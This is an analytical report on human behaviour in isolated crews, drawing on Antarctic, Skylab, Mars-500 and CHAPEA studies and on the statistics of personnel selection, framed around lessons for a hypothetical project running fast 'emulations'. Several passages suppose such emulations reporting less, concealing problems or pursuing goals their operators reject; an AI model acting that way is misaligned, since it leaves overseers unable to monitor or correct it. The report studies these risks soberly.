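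The percentage combines harassment and assault, so we cannot tell from it how common either is. It also does not adjust for time in Antarctica, and a woman who had spent ten seasons there had more opportunity to experience either than a woman who had spent one. It may be too high or too low, because women who had suffered harassment might have been especially keen to take part, or especially reluctant. Even if the true figure were half as large, harassment would be a common experience for women in the programme, and a selector could not blame it on one or two unusual men whom the screening had missed.

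Van Puyvelde and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of women on an Australian Antarctic mission. In that study, 63% of the women reported receiving inappropriate or sexual remarks, and 36% reported seeing colleagues receive them. The questionnaire also gave the women space to describe what had happened, but none of them did.

The American programme requires its hiring company to record worrying behaviour, so the process covers conduct, which a review of mental health records does not. The requirement will work only if the people who see such behaviour recognise it as worrying. An assessor who has spent several winters at a station where sexual remarks are normal may not find them worrying.

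### What better selection could have caught

None of these people clearly had a psychiatric disorder that the selectors should have found. Vasyutin's illness was probably physical. The commander in Moscow and the man at SANAE IV behaved badly, but bad behaviour is not a disorder. After Lisa Nowak's arrest, NASA's review committee similarly said that no screening could predict an act of passion. A stricter psychiatric interview would therefore have made little difference.

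Selectors might do better by asking about past conduct. Someone who has shouted at subordinates or ignored a refusal is a worse risk than someone who has not, whatever their scores on a personality test. The best informants are people who have lived with the candidate and have nothing to gain from the answer, such as former crewmates or flatmates. South Africa already looks into candidates' past relationships, but it still approved the man at SANAE IV. He may have had no history of violence, or the people who knew of one may not have mentioned it.

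Other troubles arose from the mix of people or the conditions they worked in. Lebedev might have been happy for seven months with a different crewmate, and the quarrel at SANAE IV depended on the leader and the schedule as well as on one angry man. Harassment depends partly on whether colleagues laugh, look away or object. An agency can choose each member well and still assemble a bad team, or send a good team to a station where everyone has learned to tolerate things they would report at home.

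Outsiders also heard about these problems late or by accident. Vasyutin may have hidden his symptoms, the commander in Moscow avoided the cameras, and the public heard about SANAE IV through a leaked email. Such silence isn't always deliberate. Van Puyvelde and colleagues point out that people seldom notice how isolation is affecting them or that they are growing more tired, so a crew member may sincerely report that everything is fine when it isn't.

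This limits what an emulation project could learn by asking its emulations how they were. At SANAE IV, officials and counsellors spoke to the team almost every day after learning of the assault. If the team had been emulations running 100 times faster than people, more than three months would have passed for them between daily calls.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Dividing the number of such incidents by the number of people who have gone would mean very little, as SANAE IV shows. Nine people staying for 13 months add up to almost ten person-years, so one known assault in that team gives a rate of about one in ten person-years. But we are looking at that team only because of the assault. It was the 64th in the series, and if every earlier team had been the same size, stayed as long and had no assaults, the rate would be about one in 620 person-years.

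The second figure is no more reliable than the first, because nobody knows whether the earlier teams were peaceful. An assault in 1975 might have ended with an apology and a note in a file. Whether the public hears about an incident depends on the government involved, the victim's willingness to talk, and whether anyone on the base can email a journalist. If one programme has two assaults and one becomes public, while another has forty and two become public, the second has twenty times as many assaults but only twice as many publicly known ones.

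People also disagree about what counts as an incident. The organisers of SFINCSS-99 and Judith Lapierre agreed that a man had kissed her, but they would have classified it differently. The American survey avoids some of these problems because it collected answers directly from people instead of depending on incidents becoming public, but it measured how many women had ever been affected, not how often incidents happened.

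## What happens when crews are left to govern themselves?

Crews quarrel with the people who direct them as well as with one another. On a space station, people on the ground write most of the crew's timetable and can answer a question within seconds. Near Mars, a crew could wait more than 40 minutes for an answer, so it would have to plan more of its own work and solve more of its own problems. The evidence on this kind of autonomy comes from a couple of famous disputes in orbit, questionnaires, and simulations on Earth.

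### Apollo 7

Apollo 7 carried three men around the Earth for eleven days in October 1968, in the first crewed test of the Apollo spacecraft. The crew argued with the ground over whether to launch at all. They also complained about the food, and about spacesuits in which using the toilet took half an hour, according to the journalist Eric Niiler.

NASA wanted Apollo 7 to make the first live television broadcast from an American spacecraft. Wally Schirra, the commander, had a cold and plenty of other work, and he refused to "foul up our time lines this way", according to Discover's *Apollo 7*. The broadcast went ahead about 72 hours into the flight, and the crew seemed to enjoy it. NASA had to time the broadcast for passes over the United States because only ground stations in Texas and Florida could convert the signal.

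The more serious argument was about whether to wear helmets for re-entry and landing, as every earlier American crew had done. The new Apollo helmets had no visor that opened, so a man with a blocked nose could not pinch it and blow to relieve the pressure, and the crew feared for their eardrums. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, tried to change their minds from mission control, but Schirra would not give way. NASA recounts that each man took a decongestant pill instead and landed without a helmet.

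Both arguments were about how to carry out the mission, and nobody on board disputed its purpose. The men also knew the state of their own sinuses better than anyone in Houston. But once the crew refused, people on the ground could do very little. Slayton could argue with the men and make life difficult for them after they landed, but he could not force them to wear their helmets.

Schirra had less reason than most astronauts to care about the consequences, because he had already decided to leave NASA by the time it gave him the flight. Teasel Muir-Harmony, a curator at the Smithsonian Air and Space Museum, told Niiler that Schirra had "very little at stake". An emulation that wanted nothing from its operators would be in a similar position. His plan to leave cannot be the whole explanation, though, because his two crewmates also went without helmets.

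### The Skylab strike that never happened

The last crew of Skylab, America's first space station, did not go on strike, although a popular story says they turned off the radio one day in December 1973 and refused to work. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* goes through the transcripts day by day and finds that the crew was busy throughout.

The crew did have a dispute with the ground. Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue, none of whom had flown before, arrived in November 1973. Mission managers had provisionally extended their stay from 56 days to 84, and had added medical experiments, 50 percent more exercise, and two spacewalks to photograph a newly discovered comet. Planners normally gave a crew a few light weeks to get used to weightlessness. This time they scheduled a full workload from the start, as if the men had already adjusted, partly because the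 previous crew had got so much done by the end of its stay.

The three men fell behind. They repeatedly asked for a lighter schedule, but ground controllers did not give them one for several weeks. Neil Hutchinson, a flight director, later admitted that the planners had made a mistake.

On 27 December Carr asked mission control for an assessment of the crew's performance and a chance to discuss it. Three days later the crew talked it over with Richard Truly, the astronaut on duty in Houston, in three ten-minute sessions as they passed over three tracking stations. They proposed protecting a day off every ten days, leaving time between tasks to clear up and move around the station, and doing their exercise in one session instead of splitting it up. The crew had no further incidents over the timetable and finished more science than NASA had planned.

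The story that the Skylab 4 crew went on strike first appeared in a 1976 *New Yorker* article by the journalist Henry Cooper, who gave no source. A 1980 Harvard Business School case study, which drew heavily on Cooper's book, added that the crew had turned off the radio and dated the strike to 27 December. None of these writers had interviewed the astronauts or anyone at NASA who had worked on the mission. On the day of the supposed strike, the crew ran medical tests, observed the Sun for seven and a half hours and made three television broadcasts.

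NASA suggests several ways the strike story could have started. On Christmas Day, Skylab was out of range of every tracking station for one full orbit of about 90 minutes. The next day was a scheduled day off. Two days after that, a technical fault at the Madagascar tracking station prevented contact during one pass. According to prog.world's *Skylab*, Gibson attributed the story to a mistake by the crew, with no protest intended, and remembered the word "strike" going straight from the control room to the press. NASA found no mention of a strike in newspapers and trade journals from December 1973, so he may have been remembering later coverage. In neither account did the crew refuse to work.

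NASA has an obvious interest in denying a mutiny, but it published the transcripts soon after the mission, so anyone can check its account against them.

The crew complained accurately about its workload, and the people directing it took six weeks to act. Half an hour of frank conversation then largely solved the problem. There was no strike, which would have been the best evidence that isolated crews turn against the people directing them. An emulation that complained about its workload might also be right.

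### Do crews take out their tension on mission control?

Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has spent much of his career studying a less flattering explanation for such disputes, which psychologists call displacement. People who depend on one another for survival cannot safely show anger to each other, so they may direct it at somebody further away. An astronaut who has listened to a crewmate humming for three months might say nothing about it and then snap at the controller who asks about a checklist.

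Kanas's first large study ran for four and a half years, during the American flights to Mir. Five American astronauts, eight Russian cosmonauts and 58 people in mission control (42 Americans and 16 Russians) filled in weekly questionnaires about their mood and the atmosphere in their group. Kanas, Salnitskiy and colleagues (2001), in *Psychosocial issues in space*, reported strong evidence that crews displaced tension onto mission control. They also found that mission control displaced tension onto its own managers. The controllers went home after every shift, so people evidently do this even when they aren't isolated.

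A second study, on the International Space Station, brought the totals to 30 crew members and 186 ground staff, on missions of four to seven months. *Psychology in deep space* (Kanas, 2015) reports that this study also found displacement, as did Chinese researchers who used similar methods in a simulation in Beijing. Crews were also more cohesive when their commander was supportive.

These are large numbers for research on astronauts, and the result has held up in three settings, but the interpretation is less secure. A questionnaire can show that tense people also feel unsupported, but not that they have shifted their anger from one target to another. Displacement and poor support would both produce those answers. In December 1973, for example, the Skylab crew would have reported tension and a lack of support, both caused by the timetable. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers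 would need an independent measure of support, such as how long the crew's requests went unanswered.

Some of the friction has ordinary causes. Kanas describes a survey in which 75 astronauts and cosmonauts and 106 ground staff rated the problems that could arise between people of different cultures on a mission. Both groups ranked poor coordination between the space organisations first, followed by simple misunderstandings. A project that attributed every complaint to displacement would have an excuse to ignore the accurate ones.

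### Six men, 520 days

Mars-500 was a simulated voyage to Mars and back. Six men entered sealed chambers in Moscow on 3 June 2010 and came out on 4 November 2011. Russia had selected three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one. They were between 27 and 38 years old, had careers much like those of astronauts, and had trained together.

The crew maintained the equipment, took part in many of the project's 91 experiments and dealt with simulated emergencies. Halfway through, three of them walked on an imitation Martian surface. From day 54 to day 470, messages to and from mission control took as long to arrive as they would on a real voyage.

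*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on the men's behaviour throughout the mission. Each man wore a wrist device that recorded his movement and the light around him every minute. Once a week he answered questionnaires about mood, depression and conflicts, and took a three-minute reaction-time test in the morning and again in the evening. The men completed every questionnaire and test over the 17 months.

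On average, the crew did well, sleeping about 7.4 hours a day and reporting little stress and almost no depression. All six stayed to the end, though any of them could have left, and there were no serious unresolved conflicts. They became less active and slept more as the months went by, and they rated their workload as lower after the first quarter, so boredom was probably more of a problem than overwork.

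The men, whom Basner and colleagues identify only by letter, differed widely in ways the crew averages don't show. Each stress score in the table is one man's average over the mission. The last column shows how strongly each man tended to present himself in a flattering light, according to a pre-mission questionnaire.

| Man | Sleep | Stress (0 to 100) | Flattering self-presentation (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
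| a | At night, with naps by day | 0 | 81 |
| b | Drifted round the clock on a 25-hour day | 0.3 | 69 |
| c | Regular | 21.5 | 56 |
| d | Regular | 1.1 | 56 |
| e | Regular hours, but poor quality | 31.1 | 25 |
| f | Worsening insomnia, 6.5 hours a day | 31.5 | 81 |

The man called *e* reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks. They amounted to mild depression in seven of the weeks and moderate depression in one. Only *f*, who had insomnia, performed worse on the reaction test. He accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses, which could be dangerous when he had to dock a spacecraft. Crew members *a* and *b* kept unusual hours, so for a fifth of the mission one or the other was asleep while everyone else was awake, or awake while everyone else slept. Basner and colleagues conclude that only *c* and *d* showed no disturbed behaviour or distress.

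Even that conclusion is debatable, because *c* rated himself almost exactly as tired as *f* rated himself, and more stressed than three of the others did. It is also hard to trust *a*'s self-reports. He recorded no stress for 17 months, and had one of the two highest scores for presenting himself well. The depressed man had by far the lowest score, so he may have been the unhappiest member of the crew or just the most honest. A selector who relied on questionnaires would probably have preferred *a*.

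But dishonesty cannot explain everything. Crew member *f* scored as high as *a* for flattering self-presentation and still reported more stress than anyone else. The wrist device and the reaction test would have shown his trouble even if he had denied it.

The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. This is roughly what we would expect from Kanas's hypothesis, but the same objection applies. Mission control set the tasks, so the men had more to argue about with it than with one another. Conflicts with mission control were most frequent in the 30 days around the landing, when there was most to coordinate. In those weeks the crew also contacted mission control more often and criticised it more.

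These counts come from weekly forms, so an argument that lasted three weeks could count three times. Crew members *e* and *f* also reported 85% of all the conflicts, while the other four men together reported about seven conflicts in 17 months. Most of the crew either did not feel the tension with mission control or did not record it.

Basner and colleagues suggest that more autonomy might have reduced the friction, which is plausible, but Mars-500 did not test it. The crew reported 23 conflicts with mission control before the landing period and 12 after it. The communication delay cannot easily explain the drop, because it applied during most of both periods. The men may have learned to work with the controllers, or run out of things to disagree about.

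The differences between the men appeared early and lasted. More than half of the variation in their answers came from stable differences between individuals rather than changes from week to week. So watching people for the first month or two of isolation may reveal a good deal about the following year, at least for problems that begin early.

### Is the third quarter the worst?

Many people who study isolated crews have expected morale to sink in the third quarter of a mission, because the novelty has gone and the crew realises that about as much time remains as has already passed. The idea is appealing partly because it is precise. If it were true, planners would know when to send parcels from home.

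Kanas and colleagues looked for the effect in the Mir crews on 21 scales and found it on none. At the usual standard of statistical significance, we would expect about one scale to show a false effect by chance. The 30 crew members in the two station studies also showed no significant change in mood or group atmosphere over time. Thirty people are too few to rule out a small dip, but a large one that affected most crews should have been visible.

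The Mars-500 results are more ambiguous. Basner and colleagues divided the mission into 130-day quarters and also report no third-quarter effect, but some of the averages got worse after the midpoint. In the table, 100 is the worst possible score.

| Self-rating (0 to 100) | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
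| Feeling sick | 9.4 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Tiredness | 23.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.3 |

Depressive symptoms roughly doubled, but from almost nothing, and most of the increase came from crew member *e*. They stayed nearly as high in the last quarter, and confusion kept rising. A third-quarter dip requires a recovery near the end, and there was little sign of one. Tiredness peaked earlier, in the second quarter.

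Other evidence suggests that the second half of a mission can be harder in some ways. Ten space station astronauts kept journals for the researcher Jack Stuster, who found 20% more interpersonal problems in the second half. Crews in the Mir study felt that their leaders supported them less as the mission went on. In the two European simulations before Sandal's study, tension peaked three times, the last near the end. These results conflict about the timing, and none singles out the third quarter.

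There is probably no general third-quarter slump, though some people may gradually do worse in the second half of a mission. The usual explanation for a slump depends on the crew knowing when the mission will end. Every crew in these studies had an end date, but an emulation without one would have no third quarter.

### A delay of fifty seconds

Mars-500 could not isolate the effect of the communication delay. An experiment on the International Space Station came closer. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground worked through ten tasks, six with normal communication and four with a delay of 50 seconds each way (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*).

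Experts chose a mix of critical and non-critical tasks, some new to the crew and some familiar. The four delayed tasks covered each combination: the weekly cleaning, loading rubbish into a cargo ship, repairing research equipment and maintaining a spacesuit. The crew did four tasks early in the mission, two in the middle and four late, so that the results would not simply reflect how long they had been in space. After each task, everyone rated performance and commented on stress and the support they had given or received.

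This study found longer tasks, more frustration and lower well-being under delay. Its design was careful, but four delayed tasks are a small basis for any conclusion. The tasks also differed from one another, so the effects of a problem specific to one task, such as an awkward spacesuit, would have been partly attributed to the delay.

The astronauts liked the study and thought the delay realistic, but said there had been too few tasks and that some, such as wiping down a wall, involved too little conversation for a delay to matter. One of them said, "I feel like I didn't participate enough to really bring in useful data." They asked for more complicated and urgent tasks, preferably in a simulator on Earth.

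The station's managers had suggested a delay of 50 seconds because it was long enough for the study without putting the station at risk. The longest delay near Mars is more than 25 times as long. That may be a different kind of problem, because people can still hold a slow conversation at 50 seconds, but at 20 minutes they have to exchange written messages, as if by letter. In a NASA review of the research on delays, Parisi (2024) notes that few studies have examined how crews could solve problems at the longest delays of a Mars mission.

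Volunteers in HERA, a NASA capsule in Houston that imitates a spacecraft, have worked on problems with people in Michigan who played mission control, with various communication delays. The researchers concluded in 2026 that large teams solve complex problems best when people from different disciplines focus on the same issue at the same time. They used a computer model to simulate a larger sample, so this result depends partly on the model's assumptions. It suggests that delays do harm partly because the crew may have moved on by the time the expert on the ground is thinking about the problem.

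### Two weeks without Earth

*CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) reports that four volunteers walked out of a windowless habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026, after 378 days. CHAPEA is NASA's series of simulated years on Mars. No one who entered in October 2025 left early. Messages took up to 22 minutes each way. Two weeks of evaluations and debriefs were to follow, according to *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026), and NASA had not said when it would publish results, so the evidence so far is what the crew and a NASA scientist have said in public.

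Around the middle of the mission, NASA cut off all contact for two weeks. This simulated the period, about once every two years, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and blocks radio signals. The crew recorded their impressions during and after the silence for *CHAPEA 2* (2026), an episode of NASA's podcast.

On ordinary days, the crew could usually get an answer from mission control before they needed it. Occasionally something was too urgent to wait, so they decided for themselves and told mission control what they were doing. During the blackout they had to decide everything, although NASA had sent them instructions and data in advance. Ross Elder, the commander, pointed out that if something went badly wrong, the four of them might have dealt with it weeks before NASA heard about it.

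The crew responded by becoming more cautious. They stopped their simulated walks on Mars, because an accident would have been too dangerous without help, and stored their rubbish in part of the airlock. Two of them replaced a failed pump in the trays where they grew peppers. They also wrote their own procedures for sending two weeks of data home in order of importance, since sending it all at once would have clogged the link and cut them off again.

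James Spicer, the flight engineer, said that the silence "hasn't been terrible" and that the crew could keep their own schedule. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, found the habitat eerily quiet without messages from mission control. When contact resumed, the crew went straight back to a full timetable, with little time to catch up with their families. Ellis's main lesson from the year was that a Mars crew needs "a highly integrated ground team", which suggests that she had not come to resent mission control.

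The crew also had an easier fortnight during the blackout, because they stopped doing some of their most demanding work. If their mood did improve, either the lighter schedule or the freedom could explain it. They were also speaking on NASA's podcast, where few people would criticize the agency. Sara Whiting, the NASA scientist on the podcast, said the first CHAPEA crew went through the same blackout so that researchers could combine the data. That will give them eight people, in two crews, to compare.

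### Happier, quieter or disobedient

More autonomy could improve a crew's morale, reduce how much it tells the people at home, or lead it to pursue goals those people do not share. A happy crew may still report little, and its silence does not necessarily mean it has stopped doing what its directors want. An emulation project would have to distinguish these effects. It would presumably welcome high morale and could tolerate some silence, but an emulation pursuing its own goals might defeat the purpose of running it.

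Most of the evidence that autonomy improves morale covers short periods. The Skylab crew worked well for the 40 days after the ground changed their timetable, but this may reflect a more reasonable timetable rather than greater freedom. The CHAPEA crew's remarks cover two weeks. In the station experiment, greater autonomy was associated with better well-being, but only over ten tasks. The Mars-500 crew spent 417 days under delayed communication and mostly reported good spirits, but there was no similar crew without the delay for comparison.

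There is better evidence, covering longer periods, that crews send less information home. Vadim Gushin, the psychologist who had led SFINCSS-99, and his colleagues found that space crews came to talk to the ground about fewer subjects and to filter what they said, and that they spoke more to some controllers than to others. Kanas reports that the researchers called this filtering "psychological closing". Solcova, Bahbouh and Lacev (2014) reported preliminary signs that the psychological distance between space station crews and mission control was growing, though they connected it with the station's division into national segments. The 2026 congress of the IAF, an international federation of space organisations, scheduled a talk on the risks of delayed contact between crews and mission control, and another comparing relationships in four crews from SIRIUS, an isolation project that ran from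 2017 to 2025.

A crew can have good reasons to say less. According to NASA, Nathan Jones, the medical officer on the first CHAPEA mission, described having to consider which observations were essential to report because the link to Earth could carry only so much. Controllers on the ground may be unable to tell this from concealment. If they hear nothing about a crew member's insomnia, they don't know whether the crew thought it trivial, was saving bandwidth or wanted to protect a friend. In Mars-500, wrist devices recorded insomnia whether or not the crew reported it. A project that expects crews to report less over time should likewise have some measurements that don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

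Crews have diverged from their directors' goals only in minor ways, and none of those described here adopted an aim that its directors would have rejected. The Apollo 7 crew refused some instructions during their eleven-day flight but still wanted it to succeed. Gushin's team thought that some isolated crews became more self-centred and began to see certain outsiders as opponents, a process they called "autonomisation". This could be an early stage of more serious divergence, but an astronaut who sees a controller as an opponent may still want the same experiments to work.

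This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the crews were volunteers, most of them careful professionals, and nearly all had reasons to stay on good terms with the people outside, including careers, families and a date for going home. Crews in simulations also knew that somebody could let them out. No crew went more than two weeks without the possibility of new instructions, and a fast emulation could live through two weeks in a few hours.

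## How well does selection predict who will cope?

Selectors can tell only a little about how someone will cope in isolation. Researchers measure the accuracy of selection by its predictive validity, the correlation between people's scores at selection and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. In the largest study of winter-overs, the traits that mattered had effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If a test's correlation with performance is 0.15, somebody who scores in the top half has about a 55% chance of performing in the top half, compared with 50% for somebody chosen at random.

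### Ratings of astronauts

*Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1994) compared the personality scores of 65 NASA astronauts with ratings of their effectiveness by other astronauts and by supervisors. A conference abstract from the same research, *Validation of Astronaut Psychological "Select-In" Criteria*, reports that astronauts with both a strong need to achieve and good interpersonal skills appeared most often in their colleagues' top five and least often in the bottom five.

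The 1994 paper links effectiveness to being agreeable, patient and free of egotism, and to being less open to new ideas and experiences. But the relationships were not linear. Astronauts with very low scores for impatience and other undesirable traits were all among the most effective, while those with high scores were found at every level of effectiveness. A selection board could therefore favour patient applicants, but it would lose some of its best people if it rejected all the impatient ones.

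*Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose and colleagues, 1993) had already found that the ratings were reliable and that the different rating methods agreed fairly well. This shows that an astronaut's colleagues shared an opinion of them, but not necessarily that they knew how the astronaut would behave after five months in orbit, since these were shuttle astronauts who flew only short missions. They were also already serving when they answered the questionnaire, so the study probably shows what successful astronauts were like at the time more than what an applicant's answers would have predicted.

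NASA does not seem to have chosen people for these traits. Musson, Sandal and Helmreich (2004), in *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection*, analysed questionnaires that 259 finalists completed between 1989 and 1995. The 63 finalists NASA accepted did not differ in personality from the 196 it rejected. This does not show how either group would have coped, because the rejected finalists never flew. NASA's review committee also found in 2007 that the board was choosing on other grounds.

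### Ratings of winter-overs

The largest study, *Predictors of behavior and performance in extreme environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, 2000), followed 657 American men who wintered at eight Antarctic stations between 1963 and 1974. It compared the Navy's screening information on each man's background, personality and interpersonal needs, such as how much he wanted to lead others or receive affection, with how the men did over the winter. The measures of how they did were ratings by companions and supervisors, a count of how often companions named each man as an ideal winter-over, and the men's own reports of depressive symptoms.

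Together, the predictors explained 9% to 17% of the variation in these outcomes. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, or a 60% to 64% chance that a man with an above-average forecast would do better than average. Even these figures overstate how well selection predicts, because the predictors included the size of the station and the harshness of its surroundings, and because a statistical procedure picked the most useful predictors from a long list. Predictors that best fit one group of men usually do worse with the next.

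The men who did well on more than one measure had served in the military, wanted little affection from others, and scored low on neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness. The low conscientiousness is surprising, since most employers want conscientious staff. Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues suggest in *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights* that a station frustrates people who need order and achievement. Equipment kept failing, messages home were slow, and before computerised inventories a mechanic might spend days looking for a spare part that was somewhere on the station. Someone who could accept a delay and do something else got better ratings than someone who insisted on finishing on schedule. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

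Grant and colleagues ran a cleaner study, since the British selectors never saw the scores on the nine questionnaires. Station commanders later reported on how 140 of those chosen had adapted. The people they considered exceptionally well adapted scored higher on openness (an odds ratio of 5.2). If 5% of people with low openness adapted exceptionally well, that ratio would put the figure for people with high openness at about 21%. The people they rated as poor tended to score high on defensive hostility (an odds ratio of 4.2) and were less likely to cope by managing their emotions.

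Grant and colleagues conclude that adding the tests would improve selection. Their odds ratios are large, but some strong associations would appear by chance, because the nine questionnaires yield more than twenty scores per person and only a small minority of winter-overs were exceptional or poor. In preliminary results for 74 people, nine were exceptional and eleven were poor. The openness result needs to be confirmed in another group of winter-overs before anyone relies on it.

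Women did better than men but were less likely to be selected. The panel may have undervalued women, or it may have held them to a higher standard, so that those it accepted were unusually good. Either way, it could have chosen better without any new test by treating women more fairly.

*Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005) reports preliminary results on three personality profiles that psychologists first described in airline pilots. People with the "Right Stuff" are ambitious and considerate, those with the "Wrong Stuff" are competitive and insensitive, and those with "No Stuff" have little drive.

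| Profile | People | Poorly adapted | Average | Very well or exceptionally well adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Stuff | 27 | 3 (11%) | 12 (44%) | 12 (44%) |
| Wrong Stuff | 10 | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 2 (20%) |
| No Stuff | 37 | 6 (16%) | 17 (46%) | 14 (38%) |

The commanders rated a slightly larger share of people with the Right Stuff highly than of people with No Stuff. Orre and colleagues thought the commanders leaned towards No Stuff, because they rated 14 people in that group highly and 12 with the Right Stuff, but the No Stuff group had ten more people. The difference in shares is far too small to mean anything in a sample of this size, so the profile may help a little or not at all.

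Newer research has not made prediction much better. Alfano, Bower and colleagues, in *Mental Health, Physical Symptoms and Biomarkers of Stress during Prolonged Exposure*, followed 110 people at McMurdo and the South Pole for up to nine months. At the start they measured each person's fear of anxiety symptoms, tolerance of distress and difficulty managing emotions, then tried to use these traits to predict three aspects of mental health at the end. Only one of the nine possible relationships was statistically significant: people who had trouble managing their emotions were somewhat less positive and engaged, with a standardised effect of −0.21. If none of the traits mattered, nine independent tests would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result.

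A person's mood before departure may be more informative than their personality. Among 119 people who wintered in 1989, Palinkas and a colleague found that depressive symptoms before leaving were the only independent predictor of depressive symptoms late in the winter.

The British and American results also conflict on openness, which was associated with exceptional adaptation at British stations but lower effectiveness among NASA's astronauts. Both results could be right, because the studies covered different jobs, outcomes and decades. In *Personality determinants of professional culture*, Musson found significant personality differences between astronauts and Antarctic personnel, and warned that psychological findings from one profession may not hold in another. Even within the Navy's programme, *Mental Health Problems in Antarctica* reports that the link between psychiatric screening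 and emotional adjustment varied with a man's job, the measure of adjustment and the time of year. An emulation project could therefore find a study to support selecting either for or against openness.

### Why the evidence is thin

Space agencies fly too few people for researchers to measure reliably how well selection predicts coping. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15, a researcher needs about 350 people, or 35 astronaut classes the size of NASA's in 2025. The 2026 paper on values and tension aboard the space station covered twelve astronauts, all men. Serious failures are rarer still. *Markers of Distress Among Antarctic Evacuees* compares four people who left McMurdo in an emergency with 84 who did not, and only two of the four left for psychiatric reasons, which is too few to derive a profile of people who break down.

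Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to predict, and the same man can do well on one of Gunderson's criteria and badly on another. Ratings by a single commander are especially doubtful, because some of the British winter-overs Orre and colleagues interviewed blamed conflicts on friendships between leaders and particular subordinates. The data may also miss the worst outcomes. Some people left the British stations early during the study, and the British Antarctic Survey did not tell the researchers why, to protect their anonymity.

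Better measures of group living now exist. *When people start getting real* (2024) describes a survey in which people in isolation answer questions about living with their crewmates. Astronauts on the space station complete a version about once every 30 days, but they answer only about the crew as a whole. Their answers could show that a crew is hard to live in but not who makes it so, which a selector would need to know.

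Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their good qualities on questionnaires, which can distort their ranking when some exaggerate more than others. *Social desirability bias in personality testing* (Sandal, Musson and colleagues, 2005) examined this problem with astronaut selection in mind. It found that favourable self-presentation had small or moderate effects on scores for unpleasant interpersonal traits and four of the five broad personality traits. Sandal and colleagues also tested 22 men who had applied for rescue work in the North Sea. Those who presented themselves most favourably did worse on tests of mental ability, and their ratings of their own performance differed more from those of two observers. Selectors might therefore treat very favourable self-presentation as a mild warning, but a sample of 22 men is too small to justify rejecting anyone for it.

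The hardest gap to fill concerns the people whom selectors reject, since nobody finds out how they would have coped.

### Correcting for the people nobody observed

Because researchers can observe only people who passed selection, they may underestimate how well a test works. If an agency accepts only calm people, calmness can explain little of the difference between them, even if it would have mattered a great deal among the applicants. This weakening of a correlation is called range restriction, and statisticians have a formula to correct for it, which Quantargo's *range.correction* gives in a guide to statistical software:

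R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

Here r is the correlation among the people selected, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. The standard deviation of the test scores, which measures how spread out they are, is s among the people selected and S among all applicants. If r is 0.15 and S is twice s, the top of the fraction is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 and the bottom is √(1 − 0.0225 + 0.09), or about 1.03, so the corrected correlation is about 0.29. The test would then explain over 8% of the variation in performance instead of about 2%, and a top-half scorer's chance of performing in the top half would rise from 55% to 59%.

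Le and Schmidt (2006) describe the formula as by far the most widely used correction, suited to selection based solely on the score. It also assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line and that people scatter equally widely around that line at every score. Astronaut selection probably violates at least two of these assumptions. Rose and colleagues found relationships that were not straight lines, and NASA has never chosen anyone by a personality score alone. Halving the spread of scores would also take severe selection. If scores followed a bell curve, an agency would have to accept only about the top quarter of applicants on that test.

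In a 2022 paper, Paul Sackett and three other psychologists argued that the formulas for such corrections were sound but that researchers had often misused them when combining studies of ordinary jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain the mistake in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). In some studies, researchers test applicants and later see how the successful ones perform, and the range of scores may shrink a lot. But in about 80% of studies, they test people who already have the job, and the employer almost never used that test to hire them, so their scores are nearly as spread out as applicants' scores would be. Researchers took the large correction from the first kind of study and applied it to both kinds.

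The table compares the older estimates, which Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998, with the revised ones. All are for performance in ordinary jobs.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 (0.23 in this century's studies) |
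| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | – | 0.09 |

Newer data account for some of the changes, and validity still varies widely around the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average, but their validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings. NASA's move to asking every finalist about the same competencies still looks like an improvement. Combining several methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues found that the average validity of many combinations of common methods fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 under the new estimates.

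The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can be substantial even among people already in the job. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, if the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten and used a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test. Space agencies easily meet the first condition but probably not the second for personality, because NASA's successful and unsuccessful finalists had such similar traits. Earlier stages may have narrowed the range of traits, since a timid person is unlikely to become a test pilot, but nobody knows by how much. If the spread of scores were only 10% wider among applicants than among astronauts, a correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.16. The large correction in the worked example is therefore closer to an upper limit for these traits than to a best guess.

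### Predicting a rare breakdown

According to Palinkas's *On the Ice*, about 5% of Americans who winter in Antarctica develop symptoms that meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder and need treatment. That rate is no higher than among Americans in general, but the winter crews had all passed a screening meant to exclude anyone at risk. A programme might want to add a further test.

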